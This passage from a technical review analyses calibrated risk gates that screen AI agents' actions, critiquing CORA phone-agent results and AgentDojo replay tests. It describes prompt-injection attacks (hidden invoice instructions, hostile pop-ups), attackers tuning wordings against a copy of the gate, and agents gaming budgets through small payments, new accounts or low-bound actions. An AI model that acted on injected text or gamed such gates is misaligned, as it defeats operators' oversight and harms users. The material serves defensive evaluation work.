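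The proof uses no probability. It covers new apps, new models, dependent steps and attackers, provided the gate receives a report of each executed harm before the next decision. It gives no guarantee for any particular day. Suppose the threshold has risen to 1 during a quiet period, and an attacker then sends a run of harmful requests that each score 0.10. The gate executes 19 of them before the threshold drops below 0.10. The threshold then needs about 1,080 proposals without executed harm to climb back to 0.60, and until then the gate interrupts ordinary work more than before. A larger η shortens the run of harms but makes the threshold swing more.

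This rule does not need the outcomes of actions that the gate holds back, because they have zero executed harm whatever their labels. But it can detect that a threshold is too loose only from harm that has already happened. Unnoticed harm also counts as zero, so if users notice only half of the executed harms, the rule keeps the rate of noticed harm near 1% while the true rate is near 2%.

The missing outcomes matter more when a developer recalibrates with CRC on a log from a gated agent. In the first invented example, a gate with τ = 0.60 held back 82 of 1,000 actions, 12 of them harmful, and executed 8 harmful actions. If the log records the 82 as harmless, it contains only 8 harms. CRC with a 1% budget allows 9, so it picks the loosest threshold, and the new gate executes all 20 harmful actions, twice the budget. If the log records the 82 as harmful, the threshold can hardly ever rise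 again, even if the estimator was wrong about most of them.

When a person can judge an action from the proposal alone, reviewing the held-back actions supplies the missing labels. For harms that show only afterwards, the developer could execute a random tenth of the held-back actions and count each resulting harm ten times. The average is then correct, but the largest possible loss is 10 instead of 1, which makes the correction for the new case ten times as large. With 1,000 cases, the correction uses up almost the whole 1% budget. With 9,999 cases, it leaves room for a weighted total loss of 90. The experiment would also cause about 1.2 extra harms per 1,000 actions in the example, which few users of a banking agent would accept.

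### How far a new policy may depart from a safe one

When the change comes from the agent itself, the developer may know the weights exactly. Prinster and colleagues use this in conformal policy control. A policy assigns a probability to each possible action in a given context. The developer has a safe policy, whose expected loss is already within α, and an optimised policy that performs better but may cause more harm. The optimised policy could come from training the same language model further.

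The developer can estimate the new policy's risk without running it by reweighting data from the safe policy, using the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for each action. But a developer who does this for twenty candidate policies and deploys the least conservative one that looks safe will tend to pick one whose risk was underestimated.

The method therefore makes the choice part of the calibration. For a bound β on the ratio, the constrained policy gives each action a probability proportional to

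min(optimised probability, β × safe probability).

Suppose an email agent can either save a draft or send the email. The safe policy saves a draft 90% of the time and sends the email 10% of the time, while the optimised policy saves a draft 20% of the time and sends the email 80% of the time. One in ten sent emails is harmful, and drafts never are.

| Bound β | Probability of sending | Expected loss |
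|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 33% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 50% | 5% |
| 8 or more | 80% | 8% |

A small β reproduces the safe policy and a large one the optimised policy. With a budget of 5%, the right choice is β = 2, leaving aside the correction for limited data. To apply this β, the agent draws proposals from the optimised policy and keeps every draft but only a random quarter of the sends. Of 100 proposals, 20 are drafts and 80 are sends, of which 20 are kept, which gives the even split. After a rejection the agent draws again, whereas an action gate would stop or call a person.

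To find β from data, the method starts at the smallest value and works upwards. At each value, it computes a weighted average of the losses that the safe policy incurred, and includes the new action with the largest plausible weight and the worst possible loss. It stops at the first β for which this average exceeds α.

The direction of the search matters because the expected loss may not rise steadily with β. More freedom may first lead the agent to a harmful action and later to a better, harmless one. Prinster and colleagues use the same search in a generalised version of CRC for losses that are not monotone in a threshold. In the earlier table of nine cases, a search for a harm rate of at most 25% among executed actions would stop before τ = 0.20, where the rate jumps to 33%, and so would never reach τ = 0.80.

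Starting from the safe end isn't enough to prove the bound. For the generalised threshold rule, the expected loss is at most α + Kε, where K limits how fast each case's loss can change with the threshold, and ε is the average change in the chosen threshold when the developer replaces one calibration case. A 0/1 harm loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the action's score, so no finite K exists and this theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary action gate.

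Conformal policy control avoids that obstacle because β acts on the policy and not on the loss. The clipped policy changes smoothly with β by construction, whatever the environment does. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss at the chosen β is at most

α + max(α, 1 − α) × ε,

where ε is now the average relative change in β when one calibration case changes. If α = 1% and ε = 2%, the bound is just under 3%. So a small budget needs a very stable calibration.

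The theorem also assumes exact weights. After several rounds of policy improvement, computing them is infeasible because it requires summing over every possible order of the data. The practical algorithm instead treats all past data as draws from one mixture of the earlier policies and takes the new action's weight from the largest value in a sample. The experiments therefore test an approximation to the procedure in the theorem.

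### Three experiments on medical answers, data selection and sequences

The first experiment tests the generalised threshold rule without policy control. It uses about 4,850 medical questions that GPT-3.5-Turbo answered. GPT-4o split the answers into individual claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo checked each claim against a reference answer. The rule removes claims with low confidence scores, and the loss is the fraction of the remaining claims that are false. Prinster and colleagues tried 20 budgets from 0.5% to 10%, testing each on 25 random splits that used 70% of the data for calibration.

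The average share of false claims stayed at or below every budget. The rule also kept at least as many true claims as *Learn then Test* and as CRC with each loss replaced by its worst value over stricter thresholds. Part of the advantage over *Learn then Test* arises because that method provides a stronger, high-probability guarantee. The loss in this test jumps whenever a claim drops out, which violates the theorem's smoothness condition, so the support for the rule here is purely empirical.

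The second experiment applies policy control to active learning, in which a program chooses the data it will learn from next. The three datasets contain 8,192 records on a robot arm, 1,503 on aircraft wing noise and 33,005 on medical spending. An artificial rule marked some records as infeasible, and the program tended to choose these because it favoured uncertain cases. With a budget of 20% for infeasible choices, the method kept them at that level over ten rounds while the prediction error fell, in some cases below that of the unconstrained program. Each run started with 48 records and used about ten of them for calibration, far too few to support a 1% budget.

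In the third experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols for an artificial problem modelled on protein design. Sequences that broke a hidden rule were infeasible and received no reward. The uncontrolled model's share of infeasible sequences rose above 80% over 20 rounds of training on its own results. The controlled versions kept closer to their budgets, and those with budgets above 60% found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled model, probably because they wasted fewer trials. A budget of 60% is reasonable when a failure wastes only one simulated trial, but results at that level provide little evidence of how the method would perform at the 1% that a payment agent needs.

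None of the three tests involves an agent that uses a phone or software tools. To apply the method to such an agent, a developer also needs the probability that each policy gives to each action, which a company that rents a closed model may not be able to obtain. Prinster and colleagues also assume that the distribution of contexts stays the same, but in a task with many steps, a new policy changes the later screens as well as the actions. A developer can treat the whole episode as one action, but the ratio is then the product of the ratios at every step. If each of 50 steps has a ratio of 1.1, the episode has a ratio of about 117, and a handful of past episodes will dominate the weighted average.

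Conformal policy control fits best where an agent takes one consequential action per task and its owner trains it in small steps. The guarantee covers changes in the data caused by a new version of the agent, but not those caused by a new app or an attacker.

### A fixed budget for the total cost

Under the rates discussed so far, total harm can keep growing for as long as the agent runs. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, uses ideas from insurance to limit that total. Each action with outside effects has a toll equal to the risk of executing it minus the risk of a safe default. For "pay invoice", the default might be to draft the payment for approval. The contract fixes the default in advance, so an operator can't choose one that makes the toll look small.

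The gate starts with a budget B₀ and computes an upper bound on each action's cost. It executes an action only if the bound is no more than the remaining budget, and then subtracts the bound from that budget. Suppose the budget is €100 and four actions have bounds of €40, €35, €30 and €20. The gate executes the first two and has €25 left. It refuses the third, executes the fourth and ends with €5.

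Chen proves that if all the bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, the tolls of the executed actions add up to at most B₀ with at least that probability. This follows because the gate subtracts the bound of each executed action from B₀ and never subtracts more than is left, so these bounds total at most B₀, and when the bounds hold, each true toll is no larger than its bound.

This part of the argument holds however the data change, but its condition, that every bound holds, is hard to meet. If each of 100 independent bounds holds with probability 99%, the chance that at least one fails is 63%. To keep that chance below 5% without assuming independence, each bound must hold with probability 99.95%, which requires at least 1,999 calibration cases with ordinary conformal methods. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026), which implements the gate, divides the permitted error among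 the actions on a schedule set in advance.

Those calibrated bounds also depend on exchangeability. Chen notes that exchangeability generally fails when the agent's behaviour depends on the bounds, and the paper has no theorem for adversarial use. An agent that learns to propose actions with low bounds will tend to find actions whose bounds are too low.

The guarantee also limits tolls rather than actual losses. If the toll is an expected loss, a rare large loss can far exceed the budget even when every bound is correct.

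Chen lets the charge depend on the cumulative total, which helps against gaming because ten payments of €100 use as much of the budget as one of €1,000. This works only if the gate adds up payments across sessions and accounts. Otherwise, an agent that can open a new account can start again from zero. An agent could still game the implementation in *Insuring Every Action* with small payments, because those below a fixed cap have a toll of zero and don't draw on the budget. An operator would need a separate limit on how many of these payments the agent can make.

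### Attackers who respond to the gate

An average-case bound permits some failures, and an adaptive attacker looks for them. Suppose a gate executes 5% of the attacks in a representative collection. An attacker who can try 50 independent wordings has a 92% chance of getting at least one past the gate. An attacker with a copy of the risk estimator can test wordings in private and submit only one that passes, so the gate executes nearly every attack it receives, even though the 5% rate was correct for the collection.

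Calibration on attacked cases doesn't prevent this. It assumes that the new attack is another draw from the same collection, but the attacker chose it with the threshold in mind. Recalibrating on the latest attacks gives a valid bound for attacks of that kind until the attacker sees how the new gate behaves and chooses again.

A developer can make the bound cover an attacker's choice if the options are known in advance. Angelopoulos and colleagues replace each loss with its worst value over a declared set of changes to the input, then run CRC as usual. If a harmful transfer scores 0.83 in its original wording and 0.41 in whichever of 20 listed rewordings most favours the attacker, calibration uses 0.41 for that case. The bound then holds even if the attacker knows the threshold and picks the best listed rewording for every case. It does not cover rewordings outside the list, and nobody can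 list every sentence that might mislead an agent.

Without such a list, the distance bound still limits the expected executed-harm rate to at most α + q if the attacker controls only a share q of the cases and the others are unchanged. For a shop's refund agent that reads messages from anyone, q may be close to 1.

The online rule's long-run average guarantee holds even against an attacker who sees every threshold, but the rule counts all harms equally, whatever their size. At a 1% budget it permits about 100 executed harms in 10,000 actions, and the attacker can save them for the largest transfers. A cap on the amount the agent may send limits this loss without any assumption about the attacker. If the only cost of an action is the money it transfers, the amount transferred bounds that cost. A budget of €500 then limits the total loss to €500, but it also stops the agent from paying a legitimate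 €600 invoice.

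## Tests of a calibrated gate on phone agents

Feng and colleagues published CORA as a preprint in April 2026. They tested its gate on held-out steps from their own data and on three benchmarks outside the calibration data, where the CRC bound does not apply. The held-out results are more informative.

### Two models around one agent

CORA protects AutoGLM, a vision-language model with 9 billion parameters that reads a phone's screen and proposes taps, swipes and typed text. It leaves AutoGLM unchanged and adds two models, the Guardian and the Diagnostician. Feng and colleagues made both by adapting a multilingual version of AutoGLM with a small set of extra weights.

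The Guardian estimates risk from the goal, screen, history and proposed action, which is given as text, for instance a tap with its coordinates. A small added layer, the risk head, converts the network's final internal state into a score between 0 and 1. The training set had 1,588 labelled steps, and each harmful step counted three times as much as a harmless one, which pushes scores upwards. The Guardian has the same origin as the agent, so both may misread the same button.

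When the gate holds back an action, a second model called the Diagnostician writes a short explanation, names the type of harm and picks one of three interventions. These are asking the user ("confirm"), telling the agent to reconsider ("reflect") and ending the task ("abort"). The Diagnostician was trained on 502 examples.

Goal-Lock controls what the two models receive as instructions. The user's goal has its own input field and stays fixed after any initial clarification, while all screen text is marked as untrusted evidence. In one example, a user wants the cheapest daytime flight from Paris to Malmö, and the screen shows an alert with instructions for the agent to open a link and contact customer service. The Guardian still judges the next tap against the flight-booking goal. On their project page, Feng and colleagues advertise "immunity" to such attacks. That claim is too strong, because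 both models still read the hostile text and could be misled by it.

CORA requires little extra computation. AutoGLM took 20.5 seconds per step without CORA and 21.4 seconds with it, although steps with an intervention took 34.1 seconds. A complete episode averaged 110 seconds, which implies about five steps.

### The Phone-Harm benchmark and its labels

Phone-Harm has two halves. Harm-150 contains 150 harmful tasks written by people, and Normal-150 contains 150 harmless tasks in the same apps. The harmful tasks cover 29 apps, many of them Chinese, such as WeChat, Taobao and Alipay. They divide equally into three types:

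- **Misuse:** the user asks for something harmful, most often the theft of private data (54% of these tasks).
- **Injection:** text on the screen tries to redirect the agent, mainly through advertising banners (36%) and pop-ups (34%).
- **Misbehaviour:** the user's goal is harmless but the agent makes a dangerous mistake, such as sharing more private data than the task needs.

Letting the user choose the risk budget works poorly for the misuse tasks, because a user who wants to steal data can choose a large one. Someone else has to set the budget for those tasks.

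In the automated evaluation, the language model Qwen-3 labels the steps. Feng and colleagues report "high concordance" with human annotators but give no figure. Qwen-3's instructions also make its labels depend heavily on what the agent writes about its plans. For misuse, Qwen-3 must look for harmful intent in the agent's reasoning. For injection, it receives only the pop-up's text and the agent's reasoning, and must say whether the agent intends to close or ignore the pop-up. An agent that plans to close a pop-up but taps the link inside it could therefore be labeled safe. The *SEAM* tests found a similar gap between agents' verdicts and their actions.

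None of the Phone-Harm tasks come from the process that produced the training and calibration data, so Phone-Harm is a fair test of whether the Guardian generalises. For the same reason, Phone-Harm steps are not exchangeable with the calibration steps, so the theorem does not guarantee a limit on the harm rate there.

### What calibration changed on held-out steps

The ablations, which remove or replace one part of the system at a time, use 1,075 held-out steps and a harm budget of 5% of steps. At about five steps per episode, that budget would allow harm in up to a quarter of episodes. Yu and colleagues, who calibrate on whole episodes, accordingly describe CORA's target as harmful executed actions.

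The reported percentages all correspond to whole numbers of steps, so the table can show counts.

| Gate | Threshold τ | Steps executed | Harmful steps executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Goal-Lock | 0.5 | 922 (85.8%) | 6 (0.56%) |
| With Goal-Lock | 0.9 | 957 (89.0%) | 20 (1.86%) |
| With Goal-Lock | 0.952, calibrated | 967 (89.95%) | 26 (2.42%) |
| Without Goal-Lock | 0.5 | 959 (89.2%) | 52 (4.84%) |
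| Without Goal-Lock | 0.9 | 1,009 (93.9%) | 70 (6.51%) |
| Without Goal-Lock | 0.378, calibrated | at most 959 | 45 (4.19%) |

With Goal-Lock, the calibrated gate executed more steps than any of the fixed thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9, including a larger number of harmful steps. Compared with τ = 0.9, it executed ten more steps, six of them harmful. Feng and colleagues count it as an advantage that no fixed threshold in the test matched the calibrated gate's execution rate, but they tried none above 0.9.

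This is how CRC should behave when the user sets a loose budget. A user who wanted less harm would have to choose a smaller budget. With 1,075 cases, a 1% budget allows 9 executed harms. The gate let 6 through at τ = 0.5 and 14 at τ = 0.7, so the threshold would fall between those values, and the execution rate would still be at least 85.8%. On these counts, cutting the budget from 5% to 1% would have lowered the execution rate by at most about four percentage points.

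Calibration is more useful when the estimator changes. At a fixed threshold of 0.7, executed harm was 1.30% with Goal-Lock and 5.58% without it. A developer who chose 0.7 and later changed how the goal reaches the Guardian could have exceeded the budget without noticing. Calibration lowered the threshold to 0.378 for the weaker estimator and kept executed harm at 4.19%.

The same table gives good evidence that Goal-Lock itself helps. The gate executed almost the same number of steps with Goal-Lock at τ = 0.9 as without it at τ = 0.5, but 20 were harmful with Goal-Lock and 52 without it. Comparing the two at nearly equal execution rates avoids crediting Goal-Lock with a reduction in harm that comes only from stopping more steps.

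Scoring the specific action as well as the screen mattered less than the "Cancel" and "Confirm transfer" example suggests. At τ = 0.5, the gate executed 922 steps, with less harm, when the Guardian received the action, and 865 with a version that received only the screen. After calibration, the results were almost the same, with 967 steps (26 harmful) for the first version and 970 (29 harmful) for the second. The benefit appeared at strict thresholds, so it may matter more for a payment agent with a 1% budget than it did here.

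It is less clear how the thresholds were calculated. For 1,075 cases and a 5% budget, the CRC rule allows 52 executed harms. The gate without Goal-Lock had exactly 52 executed harms at τ = 0.5, so the rule would have accepted that threshold on these steps. The reported threshold is 0.378, so Feng and colleagues must have calibrated on other cases or used a different rule.

If the threshold was calibrated on other cases, the 1,075 steps are a proper test set. A threshold that used the whole budget should then let through about 54 harmful steps on average, about twice the 26 observed with Goal-Lock. Tied scores might explain the gap, and so might dependence between steps, because at five steps per episode the pool contains only about 200 episodes. Keeping each episode on one side of the split prevents leaks between training and test data, but it doesn't make single steps exchangeable, because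 calibration steps from the same episode resemble one another more than they resemble a step from a new episode.

### Harm after the second model decides

Another ablation replaced the Diagnostician with simple rules. At the calibrated threshold of 0.952, executed harm was 5.67% with the Diagnostician and 8.84% with the rules. Both figures exceed the 5% budget and are more than twice the 2.42% reported for the same threshold in the other ablations.

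Feng and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the counts suggest a cause. The gate alone executed 967 steps, 26 of them harmful. With the Diagnostician included, the total rises to 1,003 steps, 61 of them harmful. The Diagnostician therefore probably let 36 of the 108 held-back steps go ahead, nearly all of them harmful. The simple rules seem to have released 71 steps, again nearly all harmful.

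On this reading, the Guardian did well, since at least 69 of the 108 steps it held back would have caused harm. The second stage then undid part of that protection by releasing some of those steps. Executed harm would have been 2.42% if they had all stayed blocked. Instead, 61 harmful steps were executed, where the 5% budget would allow about 54. That excess is small enough to be chance. Whether or not it is, the theorem's guarantee does not cover this result, because CORA calibrates the gate's decision and not the Diagnostician's.

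A developer could extend the bound to the second stage by recording a loss whenever a harmful action is executed, whichever component allowed it. If the Diagnostician's verdict on an action does not depend on τ, this loss still never falls as the threshold rises, so CRC applies. On these counts, the calibrated threshold would have been below 0.9, because 56 harmful steps went through at 0.9 and the rule allows 52. Very small budgets might be impossible to meet, however, because the Diagnostician could still release harmful actions even if the gate held back everything.

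### The comparison with prompts, keywords and a critic

On Harm-150, Feng and colleagues compared CORA with four agents that had no gate and with three safeguards added to AutoGLM: a self-check prompt, a keyword gate and a model critic. The keyword gate blocks an action if the agent's reasoning or proposed action contains a term such as "wire transfer", "verification code" or "ransomware". The critic, an untrained copy of the model behind the Guardian, approves or blocks each action.

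Two of the agents are listed in the paper's tables as GPT-5 and Gemini-3, but according to its appendix they are the smaller GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The last column below is the executed-harm rate divided by the "Goal Achievement Rate", which the appendix defines as the execution rate. By the paper's definitions, the last column should equal the one before it.

| Method | Executed-harm rate | "Goal Achievement Rate" | Harm among executed steps, reported | Harm among executed steps, recalculated |
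|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.40% | 37.50% | 0.34% | 1.07% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84% | 43.33% | 0.58% | 1.94% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 5.73% | 54.55% | 11.82% | 10.50% |
| AutoGLM | 3.58% | 44.44% | 6.42% | 8.06% |
| AutoGLM with self-check prompt | 4.30% | 45.45% | 7.51% | 9.46% |
| AutoGLM with keyword gate | 24.37% | 47.47% | 22.59% | 51.34% |
| AutoGLM with critic | 4.30% | 46.46% | 7.97% | 9.26% |
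| CORA | 4.37% | 79.80% | 5.34% | 5.48% |

None of the eight rows matches. In three of them, the reported harm rate among executed steps is lower than the rate among all steps. This is impossible because the two rates have the same numerator and the number of executed steps cannot exceed the total number of steps.

The "Goal Achievement Rate" can't be an execution rate for the ungated agents either, because without a gate every proposed action goes ahead and the rate should be 100%. The main text describes the same measure as "task-level intervention correctness", which fits the numbers better. Six of the eight Goal Achievement Rates are whole numbers divided by 99, while the executed-harm rates of AutoGLM, its three variants and UI-TARS fit a denominator of 279. The two columns seem to count different things, perhaps tasks in one and steps in the other. CORA's 79.80% does not show that users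 achieved their goals, and in the misuse tasks the agent should have stopped them from doing so.

CORA's calibrated gate did not reduce AutoGLM's rate of executed harm in this comparison. The rate was 4.37% with CORA, about the same with the prompt or the critic, and 3.58% with AutoGLM alone. If the rates were calculated from about 279 steps, the difference between CORA and AutoGLM alone is only two steps, so the result doesn't show that CORA made the agent more dangerous.

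The keyword gate's result is harder to accept. A gate that only blocks actions cannot add harm to a given sequence of proposals, yet executed harm rose from 3.58% to 24.37%. Feng and colleagues attribute this to hand-written triggers that do not generalise. That would explain why the gate missed harmful actions, but not why harm rose nearly sevenfold. In a live run, a blocked agent might have tried more harmful actions instead, or the evaluation might have counted wrong interventions as harm. Until someone explains the increase, it is not evidence against rule-based gates. This gate is also a poor example of them, because it looks for suspicious words and does not check whether the next tap presses a payment button.

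CORA's largest lead is in choosing the right intervention. It scored 85.29% on Intervention F1, compared with 55.93% for the keyword gate and 44.21% for the critic. The measure covers only harmful steps, and each type of harm has one correct response: abort for misuse, confirm for injection and reflect for misbehaviour. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, is then averaged over the possible responses. These three responses are the Diagnostician's own options, and safeguards that can only approve or block cannot produce two of them. By the stated formula, such a safeguard could not score above 33% unless the agent's own pauses also counted, so the reported scores again don't fit the definition. The mapping is also debatable. In a demonstration on the project page, CORA dismisses a pop-up that demands a password by text message and carries on with the task, which seems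 better than asking the user to confirm anything.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of calibration from that of training, because the Guardian learned from 1,588 labelled steps and the critic had no such training. To measure what calibration adds, a developer would have to calibrate the critic's scores too, or give both models the same training and vary only how the threshold is set. The held-out ablation varied only the threshold setting for the Guardian, and the fixed thresholds led to less harm than the calibrated one. Any advantage CORA has over the critic therefore probably comes from the trained estimator.

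GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest executed harm by a wide margin, which Feng and colleagues attribute to excessive caution or early stopping. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) shows how to tell such cases apart by recording whether an agent's next action is safe, unsafe or useless at 700 risky moments from real phone use in more than 130 apps. Across eight agents, useless actions were associated with poor general performance on phones and became more common when the agents lost access to the screen image. Stronger agents did not reliably make safer choices. Without the "useless" category, a harm rate of 0.40% could reflect either good judgement or an inability to operate the phone.

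### Harmless tasks and a second safety benchmark

To represent ordinary use, Feng and colleagues combined Harm-150 with Normal-150 and gave each half equal weight. CORA's executed-harm rate fell from 4.37% to 2.19% only because the Normal-150 half contains no harm, which halves the average. With nine harmless steps for every step from Harm-150, the rate would have been 0.44%.

In the combined test, CORA intervened on only 0.42% of steps in the harmless tasks. At five steps per episode, that would interrupt roughly one harmless task in fifty, which most users would probably tolerate.

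CORA did much worse on MobileRisk, a benchmark that another group built from runs in an Android test environment. It caught 76.5% of the harmful cases but also flagged 53.9% of the safe ones. The units may differ from those in Normal-150, since MobileRisk has labels for whole runs as well as for steps, and a run is more likely to be flagged than a single step. Even so, a false-alarm rate above 50% suggests that the threshold did not transfer well to the new data.

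Feng and colleagues emphasise CORA's F1 score of 66.4% on this benchmark, compared with 19.1% for the critic. The two scores come from different mixes of harmful and safe cases. Given 100 harmful and 100 safe cases, a gate with CORA's rates would flag 76 of the harmful ones and 54 of the safe ones. About 58.5% of the flagged cases would then be harmful, in line with the reported precision of 58.65%, so CORA's figures imply that half of its cases were harmful. The same calculation gives a harmful share of about 5% for the critic and 12–13% for the prompt and the keyword gate.

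F1 rises with the share of harmful cases, even if the detector stays the same. With 5% harmful cases, CORA's detection and false-alarm rates would give an F1 of about 13%, lower than the critic's. Those two rates do not depend on the share of harmful cases, so they allow a fairer comparison. The critic caught 28.6% of harmful cases and raised false alarms on 9.8% of safe ones. CORA caught many more harmful cases but also raised far more false alarms. Testing both at the same false-alarm rate would show which detector ranks cases better, which these results do not.

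### Twenty tasks on AndroidWorld

A gate that interrupts too often also reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. Feng and colleagues measured this effect on 20 of the 116 tasks in AndroidWorld, a benchmark of everyday phone tasks. AutoGLM completed 6 tasks alone and 8 with CORA, while GPT-5 mini without a gate completed 11. Feng and colleagues suggest that the Diagnostician helped the agent recover from misplaced taps by prompting it to reconsider.

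That is plausible, but a difference of two tasks is too small to confirm it. *AndroidFlux* (2026) ran several agents twice on all 116 tasks, and one of them, GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, completed 88 tasks in one run and 77 in the other. This difference of 9.5 percentage points, with no change of model, is about as large as the gain credited to CORA. The AndroidWorld result is evidence against a large loss of capability on harmless tasks, but a moderate loss could easily go undetected in 20 tasks.

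The agent in these tests was also weak compared with those reported later in 2026. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) reports 82.6% on AndroidWorld for its own agent, and *AndroidFlux* measured 81.9% for an agent built on Gemini Flash 3.0. These scores cover the full benchmark, so they are not directly comparable with AutoGLM's 30% on 20 tasks, but the gap is wide. A stronger agent makes fewer misplaced taps and reaches the final payment or sharing screen more often, so the gate receives a different mix of proposals. The threshold of 0.952 was calibrated on AutoGLM's mix, and a developer who changed the agent would need newly labelled steps to set another.

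## Replay and stress tests on tool-using agents

Most tests of conformal gates on tool-using agents replay logged runs. The logs record every tool call and its result, so researchers can try many thresholds on the same runs without running the agent again. These tests cover more runs and more models than the phone-agent tests, but they rarely apply the gate while the agent is running.

### What replayed logs can show

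AgentDojo, a benchmark from Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), gives an agent ordinary tasks in banking, office work, Slack and travel. Some of the text its tools return contains instructions from an attacker. For example, the agent might open an invoice to pay it and find a hidden instruction to pay a different account. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. InjecAgent, from Zhan and colleagues (2024), is another benchmark for this kind of attack.

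In a replay test, researchers run the agent without a gate, label the harm in the logs and randomly divide the logs into a calibration set and a test set. The random division makes the cases exchangeable, whatever the logs contain. Yu and colleagues prove that the harm on the test set, averaged over all possible divisions, stays within the budget. Meeting the budget on average in such a test therefore shows that the code follows the rule, but it is not evidence that the budget would hold on tasks from another source.

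Replay is more informative about how much the gate interferes with the agent's work, including how many runs it stops and how many tasks the agent still completes. Repeating the division shows how much these figures depend on chance, but 200 divisions of one set of logs reuse the same runs, so they provide less evidence than 200 separate data sets. AgentDojo also combines each user task with several attacks, so a random division usually puts runs closely related to a test run into the calibration set.

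A log matches a gated run only up to the gate's first intervention. If the gate corrects one argument and lets the run continue, the events in the rest of the log might no longer happen.

### Budgets for whole runs

Yu and colleagues replayed 984 AgentDojo runs from each of two open models with 14 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B. Their harm ledger, which covers privacy leaks, payments, irreversible actions, messages and security events, recorded harm in 130 of the Qwen2.5 runs and 221 of the Qwen3 runs. They randomly split each model's runs in half 200 times, each time calibrating on 492 runs and testing on the other 492.

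One gate had a budget for the harmful-step rate, which is harm divided by the number of executed actions. The others had a budget for the share of runs with any harm, and they differed in which earlier records the risk estimator received: all of them, only those with a traceable link to the proposed action, or, as a control, a random selection of the same size.

The table compares the step-rate gate with the control version of the whole-run gate. The link-following version gave almost the same results as the control.

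| Agent | Budget | Runs with harm, step-rate gate | Runs with harm, whole-run gate | Runs stopped, whole-run gate | Tasks completed unaided, whole-run gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 5% | 13.3% | 3.5% | 51.5% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 10% | 13.3% | 7.7% | 33.2% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3 | 5% | 15.4% | 4.1% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 | 10% | 22.5% | 8.5% | 53.5% | 10.7% |

Without a gate, 13.3% of the Qwen2.5 test runs and 22.5% of the Qwen3 test runs contained harm. The step-rate gate left those figures unchanged in three of the four cases, although the step rate never exceeded 4.4%. In the fourth case, harm fell to 15.4% of runs, three times the nominal budget. The step-rate gate also used only the proposed action, not earlier records, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

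The whole-run gates met their budgets on average, as the theorem requires, but they sharply reduced task completion. Qwen2.5 completed 43.6% of its tasks without a gate and about 17% with a 5% budget. Per 100 runs, the gate stopped about 51, prevented recorded harm in about 10 and kept 27 tasks from being completed. At most one stop in five prevented recorded harm. With a 2.5% budget, Qwen2.5 completed fewer than 1% of its tasks unaided, so with a 1% budget it would have completed practically none.

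The gate stopped almost every Qwen3 run because of the weights in the risk estimator. At a 5% budget, the median threshold was 0.25 for the version that follows links. An action that sends data outside scores at least 0.37, a payment at least 0.47 and any other irreversible action at least 0.36. The gate therefore stops all of them, whether or not an attacker is involved. Even reading a private file can score above 0.25 if the estimator's input contains an earlier private file and some injected text.

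The opposite problem appeared with Qwen2.5 at a 10% budget, where the threshold was 0.99 in all 200 divisions. The estimator adds up weights in hundredths and caps the sum at 1, so this gate stops only the actions that reach the cap. Those actions all score 1, so the estimator can't rank them, and raising the threshold to 1 executes everything. The rule would have allowed harm in 48 of the 492 calibration runs, or 9.8%, but the gate let harm through in fewer than 8% of test runs because there was no usable setting between 0.99 and 1. A finer score could have let the agent complete more tasks within the budget.

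### Why a random selection of records worked as well

Following the links between records was meant to distinguish real leaks from innocent messages. At a 5% budget, it raised Qwen2.5's task completion rate by about 10 percentage points over giving the estimator every earlier record. For Qwen3, the gain was 8 percentage points at a 10% budget. Selecting records at random produced similar gains, so the benefit came from the shorter input, not the links.

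The weights may again explain the result. An outgoing message scores 0.37 by itself but 0.63 if the estimator's input also contains an unrelated private file. Dropping that file lowers the score, whether the program drops it at random or because it has no link to the message. The result reflects the crude estimator more than the value of data tracking, since a better estimator would give unrelated files no weight.

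The links did help in constructed runs. Yu and colleagues wrote 80 leaks and 240 harmless variants, such as a run in which an agent reads a private file but sends only public text. Every gate stopped all the leaks. The gate that follows links stopped none of the harmless runs, while the gate that uses all earlier records stopped a third of them and the gate that uses a random selection stopped two thirds.

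They also built 2,000 longer runs that mix private and public work. Given all earlier records, the gate intervened in every run. Given links, it intervened in only the 39% that contained a leak, but a simpler gate that saw only the proposed action did the same. When the researchers deleted 20% of the links and recalibrated, the gate stopped every run. Real logs with missing or paraphrased data could have the same effect.

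Yu and colleagues tested the gate live on Qwen2.5 in 64 AgentDojo runs, only to check that the live program computes the same scores as the replay. It did so for every proposal. The gate stopped runs about as often with an attack (22 of 48, or 46%) as without one (7 of 16, or 44%). The agent completed the task in 13 of the attacked runs and 4 of the others, and one attacked run caused recorded harm. The sample is too small to estimate a harm rate.

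### Separate budgets for recipients and other targets

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* tested its separate thresholds for each argument role on logs from six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-7B. Without a gate, attackers succeeded in 39.7% of attacked runs on average, but in only 0.7% with Qwen2.5-7B. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

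A single risk budget for all arguments failed to protect targets, as expected for a role so rare that its violations add little to the overall rate. On InjecAgent with GPT-4o mini, a gate with a 10% budget for all arguments kept violations at 2.9% overall but allowed every attacked target. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the same budget let 10.5% of targets through with an attacker's value. When targets were calibrated separately, the gate let no attacked targets through in either test.

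The results come from two risk scores. The deployable score is an argument's similarity to the untrusted text minus its similarity to the user's request. The diagnostic score is the argument's similarity to the attacker's goal, which a real gate doesn't know. The diagnostic score's AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.71 for the deployable score, is partly an artefact, because the researchers also used the text of that goal to decide whether an argument counts as violated.

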